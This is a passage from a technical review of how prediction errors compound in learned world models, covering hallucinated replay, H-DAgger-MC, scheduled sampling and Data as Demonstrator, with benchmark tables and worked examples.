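Singh used a simpler test of calibration. If a model predicts a bell curve, about 68% of real values should fall within one standard deviation of its centre. He tested the follow-up to the Robotic World Model, in which five networks predict together and their disagreement serves as the standard deviation. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of real values fell within that range. One cause is that the released code feeds the average prediction back to all five networks, so their disagreement can't build up as the error does. The share rose to 33%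 when each network continued from its own predictions. Even with the released code, ranking predictions by disagreement closely matched ranking them by error (a rank correlation of 0.90), so disagreement is still useful for finding the least accurate parts of a rollout.

Timing errors cause a similar problem in systems without noise. Lambert and colleagues show a rollout of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic example, that follows a realistic path but runs ahead of the real one. The step-by-step distance between the two is large, even though the shape of the motion is right.

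### The system matters more than the network

Lambert and colleagues carried out the first broad study of what shapes these curves. Their main test system is linear, with three state numbers:

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \omega_t.$$

Here $\omega_t$ is noise. The matrix $A$ has zeros below its diagonal, and all three diagonal entries equal $\rho$, the system's pole. Its only eigenvalue is therefore $\rho$, so disturbances eventually die away if $\rho$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The team varied $\rho$ and trained a small neural network for each value, drawing $B$ and the entries of $A$ above the diagonal at random for every trajectory.

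In the stable systems, the error fell briefly as the effect of the starting state died away, then stayed level instead of compounding. Below $\rho = 0.25$, the exact value of $\rho$ made little difference. As $\rho$ approached 1, the predictions quickly got worse, and above 1 the error grew too fast to plot. The levelling off shows how loose the Lipschitz bound can be. Even at $\rho = 0.5$, some of these matrices stretch certain differences by 50% or more in one step, so the bound would permit exponential growth.

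Noise raised the error without making it grow faster. Removing the default noise made almost no difference, while raising it from 10 to 15 times the default multiplied the error by about 15. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 raised the starting error but not its growth, as long as the size of $A$ was limited. Network size hardly mattered, and neither did training data beyond the first ten trajectories.

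In the linear experiment, $B$ changed with every trajectory, so the network could not learn what an action would do. Removing the effect of the actions cut the error about 100-fold. With the actions included, a linear model and a model that always predicts zero did about as well as the network. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a system carries errors forward than of how neural networks make them.

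The robot simulations are closer to real use. The error curves had similar shapes for cart-pole and the quadrotor, which both balance around an unstable point, but a different shape for the reacher, a robot arm that moves its tip to a target. No type of network was the most accurate on all three. The error often levelled off here too, but in most cases only after the predictions had become useless for control. Levelling off is a good sign only if the error stays well below that of the trivial baselines.

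All of these tests replay the recorded actions, whereas a policy in use picks each action from the predicted state. When Lambert and colleagues recomputed the actions from the predicted states, the error rose about tenfold on all three robots. A curve made with recorded actions can therefore greatly understate the error in rollouts used to train or evaluate a policy.

They conclude that the system's own dynamics often affect accuracy much more than the choice of model or training settings. But they compared only models trained to predict one step at a time. Singh's two networks used the same design and the same data from the same robot, and changing only the training reduced the error from 3.8 to 0.54.

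### Graphs and screenshots

Song and Cai measured six kinds of model on simulated graphs with fixed connections. Their median squared errors, over seven shapes of graph, were:

| Model | 1 step | 8 steps | 48 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple graph convolutional network | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Network that ignores the graph | 0.13 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Four other graph models | 0.0017 to 0.0031 | 0.0002 to 0.0003 | 0.0003 to 0.0004 |

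Rollout error increased with the horizon only for the simple convolutional network, although the abstract doesn't limit its description to that model. The other five models were far more accurate at 48 steps than at one, which looks like the pattern in the stable linear systems. Song and Cai also deliberately disturbed the states during rollouts with fixed connections, and the effects soon vanished. If errors fade this quickly, feeding predictions back into the model compounds them very little.

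The task was harder when the connections changed during the rollout. Models trained only on fixed graphs had about 11 times the 32-step error of models trained on changing graphs, and their error was higher in all 36 paired comparisons. A low error curve therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy when something that was constant in the training data changes during the rollout.

Screen images show a much clearer decline. Ning, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine to Act*, train an image-editing model to act as a world model of a phone. Given a screenshot and a text description of what an action changes, it draws the next screenshot, which then becomes its next input. Comparing pixels would be a poor test, since a shifted menu alters many pixels and a wrong digit alters few. A vision-language model therefore grades the images, with higher scores for greater fidelity:

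| Model | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Dreamer-9B (their model) | 70.71 | 64.21 | 48.84 |
| FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 | 65.55 | 47.46 | 40.96 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B (their starting point) | 64.00 | 42.53 | 29.61 |
| Step1X-Edit-v1.2 | 33.96 | 48.95 | 39.61 |

FireRed and FLUX are within two points of each other after one step but 11 points apart after ten, so the one-step score is again a poor predictor of later scores. The grades need some caution, because Step1X scores higher after five steps than after one, which is hard to explain except by noise in the grading or differences between the test sequences. The vision-language model that assigned the grades also wrote the descriptions used to train Infinite-Dreamer, so it isn't an entirely independent judge. Without a teacher-forced curve, we can't tell how much of the fall from 70.71 to 48.84 comes from feedback.

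### Language models as world models

A language model can also serve as a world model by predicting, from what has happened so far, the environment's text reply to the next action. These predictions are hard to score by word overlap. If the recorded reply is "the drawer is closed", then "the drawer is shut" and "the drawer is open" both match three words out of four, but only the first is right. *MemWM* (2026) warns that overlap scores can penalise paraphrases and miss errors that would change an agent's behaviour. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) likewise argues for checking whether a predicted state preserves the consequences that matter for the next action.

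Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, get round the wording by replaying actions. An agent attempts a task inside the world model, and they then carry out the same actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. These are their averages over seven agents, with a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model as the world model:

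| Environment | Exact one-step match | Success in real environment | Success in world model | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

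TextWorld has the lowest one-step accuracy, but its rollouts are much more reliable than WebShop's. If every mismatch in TextWorld made the rollout fail, only about 3% of ten-step rollouts would succeed. Most mismatches must therefore be harmless, and many are probably different wordings of the same state.

Similar ratios can result from different failures. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, every TextWorld attempt succeeded in the world model but only 69% of the replays did, so nearly a third of the successes were false. In WebShop, the success rates in the model and on replay are close together, and both are well below the real one. There the agents mostly failed inside the model, at tasks they could have completed in the real shop. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes the consistency ratio as the share of successes in the model that carry over to reality, but Li and colleagues'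 formula doesn't compute that share.

Li and colleagues trace the drift in WebShop mainly to search results, which are too varied for the model to generate accurately. When they started the rollouts from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Drift also depends on the agent's behaviour. A SciWorld model trained only on GPT-4o's trajectories gave GPT-4o-mini a ratio of 0.49, and training on the same number of trajectories from four different agents raised it to 0.81.

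Wang and colleagues provide the error curves that replay tests lack. In CEO-Bench, a simulated company, a language model that predicts one week after another from its own output scored 92.5 out of 100 at one step and 70.3 at ten. Copying the last known figures scored 90.1 and 59.2, so the model's lead grew from 2.4 points to 11.1 even as its accuracy fell. In ScienceWorld (SciWorld), the same method fell from 94.5 to 73.7. A version that predicts the target step directly, without feeding predicted states back, fell from 97.0 to 79.6. Most of the decline there seems to come from the difficulty of predicting further ahead, and a smaller part from feedback.

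They also measured the carried error directly by inserting a fictitious loss of $5,000 a week into the model's written summary of the company, then letting the model update the summary step by step. The false fact lowered the score by 8.0 points after one step and 12.0 after ten, and the drop stayed between 8 and 14 points throughout. An irrelevant false fact had almost no effect. In this model, then, an old error persisted without growing exponentially.

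## How does hallucinated replay train a model to correct itself?

Hallucinated replay, which comes from Talvitie's *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (2014), adds states from the model's own rollouts to its training data. It pairs each of these states with the real next state from the recording, so the model learns to predict what really happened next from an incorrect input. The targets come from the recording because it is usually impossible to observe what the real system would do in the states the model produces.

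More exactly, the model predicts an observation $o_t$ from a context $c_t$, which holds the latest actions and the observations before $o_t$. Ordinary training fits the recorded pairs $(c_t, o_t)$. Hallucinated replay adds more pairs in three steps:

1. Pick a recording and a time $t$ at random.
2. Replace one or more of the recorded observations in $c_t$ with samples from the current model, which gives a hallucinated context $\hat c_t$.
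3. Add the pair $(\hat c_t, o_t)$ to the training data.

Fitting these pairs can remove the extra error on unfamiliar inputs, the $D$ of the earlier bound, and also bring the rollout back toward the recorded trajectory. If the model fits them perfectly, the rollout returns to that trajectory in one step, however strongly the system itself amplifies errors.

Talvitie tried three ways of building the hallucinated context. The models in the experiments used the last two observations, so the options were:

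| Variant | What the model generates |
|---|---|
| Shallow Sample | The latest observation only |
| Deep Sample | One observation, either the latest or the one before it |
| Deep Context | Every observation over the last $l$ steps, each sampled from a context that includes the earlier samples |

Shallow Sample imitates the moment just after the first error in a rollout. But an erroneous observation stays in the context for another step even if the model recovers from it, and Deep Sample covers that case too. Deep Context is closest to real use, where the whole context eventually consists of the model's own output. Long rollouts produce very noisy samples, so Talvitie drew the rollout length $l$ with probability $1/2^l$, which made half of these rollouts a single step long.

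### Mini-Golf

The main test was a video game with black-and-white images of 20 by 3 pixels, showing a ball, a wall, and a pit with a cover that slides back and forth. The agent can hit the ball once and otherwise waits. After a hit, the ball rolls right, knocks down the wall, bounces back to the left edge and rolls right again. If the cover is in the correct position by then, the ball reaches the far side and the agent receives a reward of 1. If not, the ball falls into the pit. The agent only has to choose when to hit the ball, but it needs a long rollout to find the right moment.

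The model predicts each pixel separately from a small neighbourhood around it in the last two images, together with the last two actions. A neighbourhood of 9 by 3 pixels contains enough information for perfect predictions, but Talvitie used 7 by 3, a seemingly harmless change that makes the model class misspecified. For a pixel right next to the ball, the smaller neighbourhood doesn't show whether there is a wall on the ball's other side, so the model can't predict whether the ball will bounce back. Eventually, during a rollout, a stray black pixel appears beside the ball. No recorded image contains such a pixel, so the model has no training data for the predictions around it. More stray pixels follow, and the image soon becomes unrecognisable.

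At every step, the planner ran 50 rollouts of up to 80 steps for each available action, with random actions after the first, and picked the action with the highest average reward. With models trained only on real data, the planner did no better than an agent acting at random. With each of the three variants of hallucinated replay, planning was near-perfect on average over 30 trials.

Their one-step predictions were no better than those of models trained on real data alone. The log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a model gives to the recorded next observation, was no higher, and for one variant it was much lower. The rollouts show that the improvement came from correcting errors. The model trained with hallucinated replay still produces the same stray pixel, but it has learned that a lone black pixel turns white at the next step.

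Deep Sample learned the fastest of the three, and Deep Context the slowest. This was unexpected because Deep Context matches the inputs of a long rollout best. Talvitie suggests that the noisy samples from long rollouts may have misled the model early in training.

In two variations on the game, the model used neighbourhoods large enough to predict the ball, but planning still failed after training on real data alone. One variation added a score display that shows a 0 or a 1 at the end. In real images, the display is a reliable sign of the reward, so the reward model came to depend on it, but in rollouts the display changed erratically. Hallucinated replay taught the reward model to use the ball's position instead, though it didn't make the display any more predictable. The other variation added a column of blinking lights that have no effect on the game but follow a pattern too long for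 the model to predict. Errors in the lights spread to neighbouring pixels and ruined the rest of the image. Hallucinated replay restored good planning here as well.

### Where it did not help

With 9 by 3 neighbourhoods, the model class contains a perfect model, and hallucinated replay brought no benefit. It lowered one-step accuracy, and its planning performance lagged behind that of ordinary replay of real data before catching up. Waiting 50 episodes before adding hallucinated pairs removed the lag.

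In Talvitie's experiments, hallucinated replay didn't help models that were still learning, even in long rollouts. Using six walls instead of one made the ball travel much longer, and the models needed higher one-step accuracy to plan equally well, but the method still gave no benefit. A half-trained model scatters wrong pixels all over the image, whereas a misspecified one repeats the same few mistakes. Talvitie suggests that scattered errors may take more data to correct than the model would need to become accurate in the first place.

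The models so far were a kind of decision tree. Small neural networks gave similar results with 7 by 3 neighbourhoods, except that for them it was the delayed start that made results worse, because the sudden change of inputs disrupted what they had learned. Networks with 9 by 3 neighbourhoods and only five hidden units learned more slowly with hallucinated replay but ended up planning better. No training method worked with two hidden units, and ordinary training was sufficient when there were enough units. Hallucinated replay therefore suits a model class that can represent much of the environment but not all of it. This is probably the usual case in practice, though results from Mini-Golf alone can't establish how often the remaining errors are regular enough to correct.

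### A tighter bound on value error

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) supplied the theory that the 2014 paper lacked. It compares three bounds on the error in predicted value, each based on a different kind of model error. When the same actions are run in the real environment and in the model, let $s$ be the real state at some step, $z$ the model's state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next real state. The ordinary one-step error, $1 - \hat P(s' \mid s, a)$, is the probability that the model fails to predict $s'$ from the real state. The hallucinated one-step error, $1 - \hat P(s' \mid z, a)$, is the probability that it fails to predict $s'$ from its own state.

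For rewards between 0 and $M$ and rollouts of $T$ steps, the average value error $\epsilon_{\text{val}}$ then satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon_{\text{val}} &\le M \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\,\|D^t - \hat D^t\|_1 && \text{(multi-step)}\\
&\le 2M \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \hat P(s' \mid z, a)\big] && \text{(hallucinated)}\\
&\le \frac{2M}{1-\gamma} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (\gamma^t - \gamma^T)\, \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \hat P(s' \mid s, a)\big] && \text{(one-step)}.
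\end{aligned}$$

$D^t$ and $\hat D^t$ are the distributions over states and actions at step $t$ in the environment and in the model. The first line counts error only at the steps where the model is in the wrong state. It is the tightest of the three but hard to minimise directly. The middle line is an ordinary supervised-learning error on pairs that anyone can collect. The last line is related to the simulation lemma and effectively assumes that one wrong state loses all the reward that follows.

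To see how much the lines can differ, suppose a model goes wrong 10% of the time when it starts from a real state, and let $\gamma = 0.9$, $T = 20$ and $M = 1$. The largest possible value is then 8.8.

| What the model does after a wrong state | Multi-step bound | Hallucinated bound | One-step bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the real trajectory at the next step | 1.4 | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| Never returns | 7.2 | 7.2 | 10.9 |

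The hallucinated bound clearly distinguishes the two models, whereas the one-step bound is uninformative because it is the same for both and exceeds the largest possible value.

This chain of bounds offers a reason why two models with equal one-step error can differ so much in planning, as they did in Mini-Golf, but it doesn't guarantee a good plan. To bound the policy's shortfall, Talvitie multiplies the value error by $4/(1-\gamma)$, which is 40 here, and adds a term for the planner's own error. Even a value-error bound of 1.4 then becomes a shortfall bound of 57, when no policy can earn more than 10. A tighter upper bound also doesn't prove that minimising it produces the better policy.

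The chain requires a deterministic environment, though the model may be probabilistic, and a blind rollout policy, meaning one whose actions may depend on earlier actions but not on the state. Random actions satisfy the second condition, and so does any fixed sequence of actions, such as the candidates compared in model predictive control. If the policy reacts to the state, it may take different actions in the model and the real environment once their states differ, and the comparison then counts the effect of the policy's choice as model error. Oh and colleagues, who modelled Atari games in 2015, avoided this by choosing actions from the real state for both. Talvitie points out that this training may never include the combinations of state and action that the policy would reach in a rollout.

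### The coin that learns to turn over

To show why the environment has to be deterministic, Talvitie uses a coin that lands heads or tails with equal probability and then never moves again. If we roll out a perfect model of this coin alongside a recording of the real one, a quarter of the time the recorded coin lands heads and the model's coin lands tails. The model then correctly predicts that tails will stay tails, but the recorded target is heads. The perfect model therefore receives the largest possible error, and training to reduce that error makes it worse.

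We can work out how much worse. Suppose half the training pairs are real and the other half come from rollouts that start before the flip. When the input is heads, the target in every real pair is heads. In the hallucinated pairs it is heads only half the time, because the two flips have nothing to do with each other. The best fit to this mixture gives the coin a chance of

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

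of staying as it is at each step. The chance that it stays put for nine steps is $0.75^9$, or about 0.075, when the right answer is 1. A planner would notice the difference. If the coin shows heads now and each further step of heads pays 1, the next nine steps are worth 9, but the model predicts about 5.

Shallow Sample distorts the model's learned coin behavior less, because a sample can differ from the recorded side by legitimate chance only when it replaces the flip itself. With nine recorded steps after each flip and the same half-and-half mixture, the learned probability that the coin stays on the same side settles at 0.95 per step, or 63% over nine steps. Talvitie had already warned in 2014 that hallucinated replay doesn't suit random environments, except when the randomness is measurement noise that doesn't affect the underlying state. Such noise is harmless because the model just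 samples new noise.

Talvitie argues that determinism is a milder assumption than it sounds. Atari games, for example, are deterministic, but people often perceive them as random because they are complex. I think this defends the theorem better than the training method. Suppose the details of the throw determine how the coin lands, but they are missing from the model's input. The environment is now deterministic and the value bound holds. But the model still has to guess the outcome, and half of its guesses still receive the opposite side as their target, so it learns the same false 25% chance of the coin turning over.

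### Scheduled sampling has the same flaw

Researchers working on text generation developed nearly the same method and met nearly the same objection. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to generate sequences by predicting each token (a word, for instance) from the ones before it. At each step, the network receives the true previous token as input with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise receives one it generated itself. The target is the true next token either way. Training starts with $\epsilon = 1$, which is teacher forcing, and $\epsilon$ decreases over time.

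They tested this on image captions, among other tasks. CIDEr is a score that measures how well a caption overlaps with captions written by people:

| Input during training | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Always the true token | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 92.1 |
| True tokens, sometimes replaced by random words | 90.9 |
| Always the network's own token | 49.7 |

Scheduled sampling also helped on sentence parsing, and it was part of the team's winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Training with random words in place of the network's own predictions gave about half of the improvement, so some of the benefit probably came from making the network less dependent on its input, not from practice with its own mistakes.

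Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling aims at the wrong answer. He considers sequences of just two symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with true distribution $P$. If the network replaces $x_1$ with its own sample, the target $x_2$ is unrelated to the input, and the best prediction is simply how common each $x_2$ is overall. When the network has the right frequencies for the first symbol, the best fit to the mixture of both cases is

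$$Q(x_2 \mid x_1) = \epsilon\, P(x_2 \mid x_1) + (1-\epsilon)\, P(x_2).$$

For the coin with $\epsilon = 0.5$, this gives 0.75 again. As $\epsilon$ goes to 0, the first term disappears and the best network ignores the earlier part of the sequence. It only tracks its position and produces whatever is common there. Huszár calls such an objective improper, because the true distribution doesn't minimise it even with unlimited data and a perfect model class.

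The formula also implies that the bias vanishes in a deterministic environment. The starting state and the actions then allow only one possible $x_1$, so $P(x_2 \mid x_1)$ and $P(x_2)$ are the same.

Huszár speculates that the improper objective could win a competition because training stopped before the network reached the optimum, and that the gain was partly a coincidence of the training settings. The collapse to 49.7 fits his analysis, since always using the network's own tokens corresponds to $\epsilon = 0$. Bengio and colleagues explain the collapse more simply, saying that a network has a hard time learning the task at all from its own early output. Their scores don't show which explanation is right.

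### Hallucinated DAgger-MC and Shooter

The value bound led Talvitie to a full algorithm, Hallucinated DAgger-MC (H-DAgger-MC). It builds on Ross and Bagnell's DAgger for models, which retrains a model on data gathered by following plans made with that model. In *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning*, Talvitie (2015) had found that DAgger can do badly when the planner is far from optimal, and had adapted it into DAgger-MC, for simple rollout planners like the one in Mini-Golf.

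Each iteration of H-DAgger-MC goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting state and action. Half of these come from states that the current plan visits, and most of the rest from an exploration distribution, which should cover the states a good policy would reach.
2. From there, run the same random actions in the environment and in the model.
3. At each depth $t$, store the model's state and the action as the input, and the real next state as the target. (DAgger-MC stores the real state as the input, and this is the main difference between the two.)
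4. Update the models with the new data and plan again.

The algorithm keeps a separate model for every depth. The model for depth 5, for instance, predicts only the fifth step of a rollout, from the state that the model for depth 4 produced.

The policies are guaranteed to compare well, on average, with a good policy if four conditions hold. The exploration distribution must cover the states that the good policy visits, the planner's error must be small, and the model class must contain a model with low hallucinated error for each depth. The learning algorithm must also be no-regret, meaning that its average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The guarantee doesn't cover finding the best combination of models, because each is fitted without regard to the inputs it passes to deeper ones. Training also requires resetting the environment to chosen states, which is easy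 in a simulator but often impossible with a physical system.

Talvitie tested hallucinated replay on a game called Shooter, in which a spaceship moves along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets near the top. Each shot gives a reward of -1, a hit gives 10, and a hit in line with the bullseye gives another 10. In one version, the bullseyes move from side to side. The model's only input is the current image, so when a bullseye is in the centre, the model can't predict which way it will move next. The model could predict everything else perfectly, and an agent could earn plenty of reward without aiming for a bullseye.

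In this version of the game, the model with the lowest possible one-step error was useless for planning. When it misplaced a bullseye, the predicted target looked unlike any recorded one, so the errors spread, and the targets had usually fallen apart within a few steps. DAgger and DAgger-MC both failed, even when DAgger-MC had a separate model for each depth, but H-DAgger-MC found a good policy. With fixed bullseyes, where the model class contains a perfect model, DAgger-MC did better than H-DAgger-MC, because the deeper models in H-DAgger-MC have to learn from noisy inputs.

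These experiments took the reward function as given. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, drops that assumption and proves a bound with no term for the dynamics at all. Under the same two conditions,

$$\epsilon_{\text{val}} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s,a) - \hat R(z,a)\big|,$$

where $R$ is the real reward in the real state and $\hat R$ is the predicted reward in the model's state. This bound is never looser than the hallucinated bound once that also includes an error term for the reward.

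This matters in practice in a version of Shooter with fixed bullseyes, where the model's neighbourhoods are too small to predict the shape of an explosion. A hand-written reward function that detects explosions of the right shape is perfect in every real image, but it kept missing hits in rollouts because the model's explosions had the wrong shape. H-DAgger-MC failed with this reward function. It worked about as well as planning with a perfect model once Talvitie also trained the reward function on pairs of model states and real rewards, so that it learned what a hit looks like in the flawed model.

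### When one model serves every step

Nearly everyone who trains on self-generated inputs uses one model for all steps, because this takes less memory and data than a separate model for each depth. But in Talvitie's 2017 experiments on Shooter with fixed bullseyes, an agent using a single model did well only while the training rollouts were short. Its performance fell as they grew towards the full 15 steps, even though the model class contained a perfect model.

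The cause is a feedback loop between the model and its training data. Suppose that, several steps into a rollout, the targets have vanished from the model's image but remain in the real one. Training on this hallucinated pair teaches the model that targets can appear where there were none. Since the same model also predicts the early steps, it may now add spurious targets to images it previously predicted correctly. The next training rollouts then contain larger errors, so the model is trained to make larger corrections, which cause even larger errors.

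Using separate models at different depths prevents a model's training inputs from depending on its own predictions. For example, the inputs to the depth-5 model depend only on the models at depths 1 to 4. The depth-1 model learns only from real states, so it can converge first. The depth-2 model then receives stable inputs, and so on down the rollout. A 15-step rollout requires 14 models.

The alternative is to keep a single model and shorten the training rollouts. In Talvitie's experiment, the agent did better the shorter they were. The 2018 paper trained a single dynamics model on only the first pair of each rollout for ten iterations, and on the first two pairs after that. The first pair starts from a real state, so no training input was more than one predicted step from a real state, and only half of the later data was hallucinated. This was enough to make planning work with moving bullseyes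 over rollouts of 20 steps. However, there is no theorem for a single model and no principle for choosing the right length. Training rollouts that are too short may also leave out errors that take several steps to develop.

### The same recipe in current world models

Developers of video world models now use this method widely. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes how Matrix-Game 2.0 replaces true past frames with the model's own with some probability during training, and how Lyra 2.0 trains on its own degraded output. *Sword* (2026), a world model for training robot policies, gradually raises the share of self-generated frames, as scheduled sampling does. In *AR Forcing*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a robot navigation model to predict the real next frame from its own predicted frames. They report more consistent long rollouts and more accurate planned paths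 than with a model trained on real contexts.

The problem in the coin example also occurs in video. A generated history and the recorded continuation can each be plausible but not fit together, for example because the camera has drifted slightly. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Fréchet Forcing* that training on such pairs encourages the model to redraw the scene abruptly, much like the coin turning over. They keep the last part of the history real, so that the target follows smoothly from it, and have the model generate only what comes before.

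They also tested Resampling Forcing, an earlier method that generates the whole history, on robot-arm videos. The score is the Fréchet Video Distance between generated and real videos, where lower is better:

| Frames | Without self-generated history | Resampling Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–253 | 45.6 | 45.4 |
| 509–1,000 | 177 | 408 |
| 3,000–4,000 | 2,013 | 1,255 |

Training on self-generated history made the middle of the rollout worse and the end better, though neither model was usable by frame 3,000. On outdoor and indoor exploration videos, the same method improved the score at every horizon. The team tested Resampling Forcing as a competitor to its own method, so the original developers of Resampling Forcing might have got better results.

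More accurate rollouts don't always lead to better decisions. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2024), Aminmansour, Jafferjee, Talvitie and colleagues consider it unlikely that more accurate models will solve the problems of Dyna, in which an agent updates its value estimates from simulated experience. One reason is that the model may simulate states the agent never visits in the real environment. The values of those states are arbitrary, and the agent uses them to update its estimates for real states.

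*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) goes further, with a theorem that rollout training lowers rollout error but leaves success at control unchanged. The proof assumes that the states that mislead a planner are absent from the training data, whether or not that data includes self-generated inputs. Mini-Golf doesn't meet this assumption, because the images that ruined planning there were the model's own corrupted samples, which hallucinated replay put into the training data. The assumption is more plausible when a planner tries actions that aren't in the training data, because hallucinated replay on a fixed dataset has no real next observation for them. H-DAgger-MC can supply some of these observations, but only by trying new actions in the real environment.

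## How does Data as Demonstrator turn recorded trajectories into corrections?

Like hallucinated replay, Data as Demonstrator (DaD) trains the model to predict the real next state from a state in the model's own rollout. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, arrived at this method by treating prediction as imitation, with the recording as the expert. This let them use DAgger's training loop and its guarantee. DaD fits the model with an ordinary regression method and needs no data beyond the original recordings.

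It works in rounds:

1. Cut the recordings into one-step pairs $(s_t, s_{t+1})$ and fit a first model to them.
2. Start the model from the first state of each recording and roll it out for the length of that recording.
3. Pair each predicted state $\hat s_t$ with the next recorded state $s_{t+1}$.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new model to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then return the model with the lowest error on separate validation recordings.

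The pairs are useful because of a simple identity. If the model $\hat f$ produced the rollout, its error on one of the resulting pairs is

$$\|\hat f(\hat s_t) - s_{t+1}\| = \|\hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1}\|,$$

which is exactly its multi-step error after $t+1$ steps. So a model that fits the pairs from its own rollouts must have accurate rollouts. The catch is that fitting the pairs produces a new model, whose rollouts pass through different states. That is why one round usually isn't enough.

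### A model that shrinks too slowly

Suppose a quantity loses 10% at each step, and the recording is 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729. The first model is $\hat f(s) = 0.95s$, which shrinks the quantity too slowly. (A least-squares fit to this noiseless recording would give 0.9, so this example assumes the first model came from somewhere else.) Its rollout from 1 is 0.95, 0.9025, 0.857, and the last value is 0.128 too high.

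DaD adds the pairs (0.95, 0.81) and (0.9025, 0.729). Neither describes what the real system would do. From 0.95, the real system would go to 0.855, but the recorded trajectory has already reached 0.81 by then, and the pair tells the model to catch up with it. The best slope for a straight line through zero is the sum of input times target, divided by the sum of squared inputs. Over the three recorded pairs and the two new ones, this gives

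$$\frac{2.219 + 1.427}{2.466 + 1.717} \approx 0.872.$$

Repeating the procedure gives:

| Round | Slope | Third predicted state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.950 | 0.857 | +0.128 |
| 1 | 0.872 | 0.663 | -0.066 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.702 | -0.027 |
| 3 | 0.894 | 0.716 | -0.013 |

The first refit overshoots because the model has only one slope. Lowering it to bring 0.95 closer to 0.81 also makes the correct states shrink too fast. The next rollout is too low, so its corrections push the slope back up. As the slope approaches 0.9, the new pairs match the recorded ones more closely. The misleading pairs from the first round stay in the collection but have less influence on each refit.

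Keeping the old pairs is essential in this example. If we refit to only the latest two corrections, the slope goes from 0.95 to 0.83, 1.01, 0.76 and 1.14, swinging further from the correct value each time.

*Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) describes something similar in trained networks that imitate a slow reference solver for physical systems. The solver can compute the right next state from any predicted state, so it can serve as the expert that DaD lacks. Training puts 10% of the weight on the solver's corrections and the rest on the ordinary data. Training on corrections alone made the error 3 to 9 times higher than with this mix on every system, even though the corrections were right. Training without corrections made it about 5% to 31% higher.

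### Where the guarantee comes from

DAgger's guarantee can extend to DaD because learning a one-step model amounts to behavioural cloning, with the model as the policy. With DAgger, the policy's error grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically, as *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) recounts. But a human expert sees the state the learner has reached before correcting it, while DaD takes its correction at time $t$ from the recording, so the correction is the same whatever the model has predicted.

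DAgger's guarantee depends on a no-regret learner. We can think of training as a repeated game. In round $n$ the learner commits to a model $f_n$, then sees the pairs that this model's rollouts produce, and pays the model's average loss on them, $\ell_n(f_n)$. Its regret after $N$ rounds is

$$R_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_n(f_n) \;-\; \underbrace{\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_n(f)}_{\epsilon_N}.$$

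Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single model chosen after seeing all the pairs. A learner is no-regret if $R_N$ goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The rest of the argument is short. The models $f_1, \dots, f_N$ have an average loss of $\epsilon_N + R_N$ on the pairs from their own rollouts. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so

$$\min_n \ell_n(f_n) \le \epsilon_N + R_N.$$

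By the identity above, $\ell_n(f_n)$ is the average multi-step error of $f_n$. Once the regret is small, the best model's errors over a rollout of $T$ steps therefore add up to at most about $T\epsilon_N$, whereas the Lipschitz bound allows exponential growth. For linear or kernel regression with a regularised squared loss, Venkatraman shows that the number of rounds needed to make the regret small enough is roughly proportional to $T$.

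Refitting to every pair collected so far is a no-regret strategy if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Regularised linear regression meets this condition, but deep neural networks generally don't, so for them the linear guarantee is at best a reason to try the method.

The guarantee also covers only one unidentified model in the sequence, which may not be the last, so step 5 is a search for it using validation data. In theory, each round needs an unlimited supply of new recordings, but in practice every round reuses the same batch, so a flexible learner may memorise the corrections. Venkatraman's random forests tended to overfit in this way as the rounds went on, so he made each leaf of a tree cover more examples as the dataset grew.

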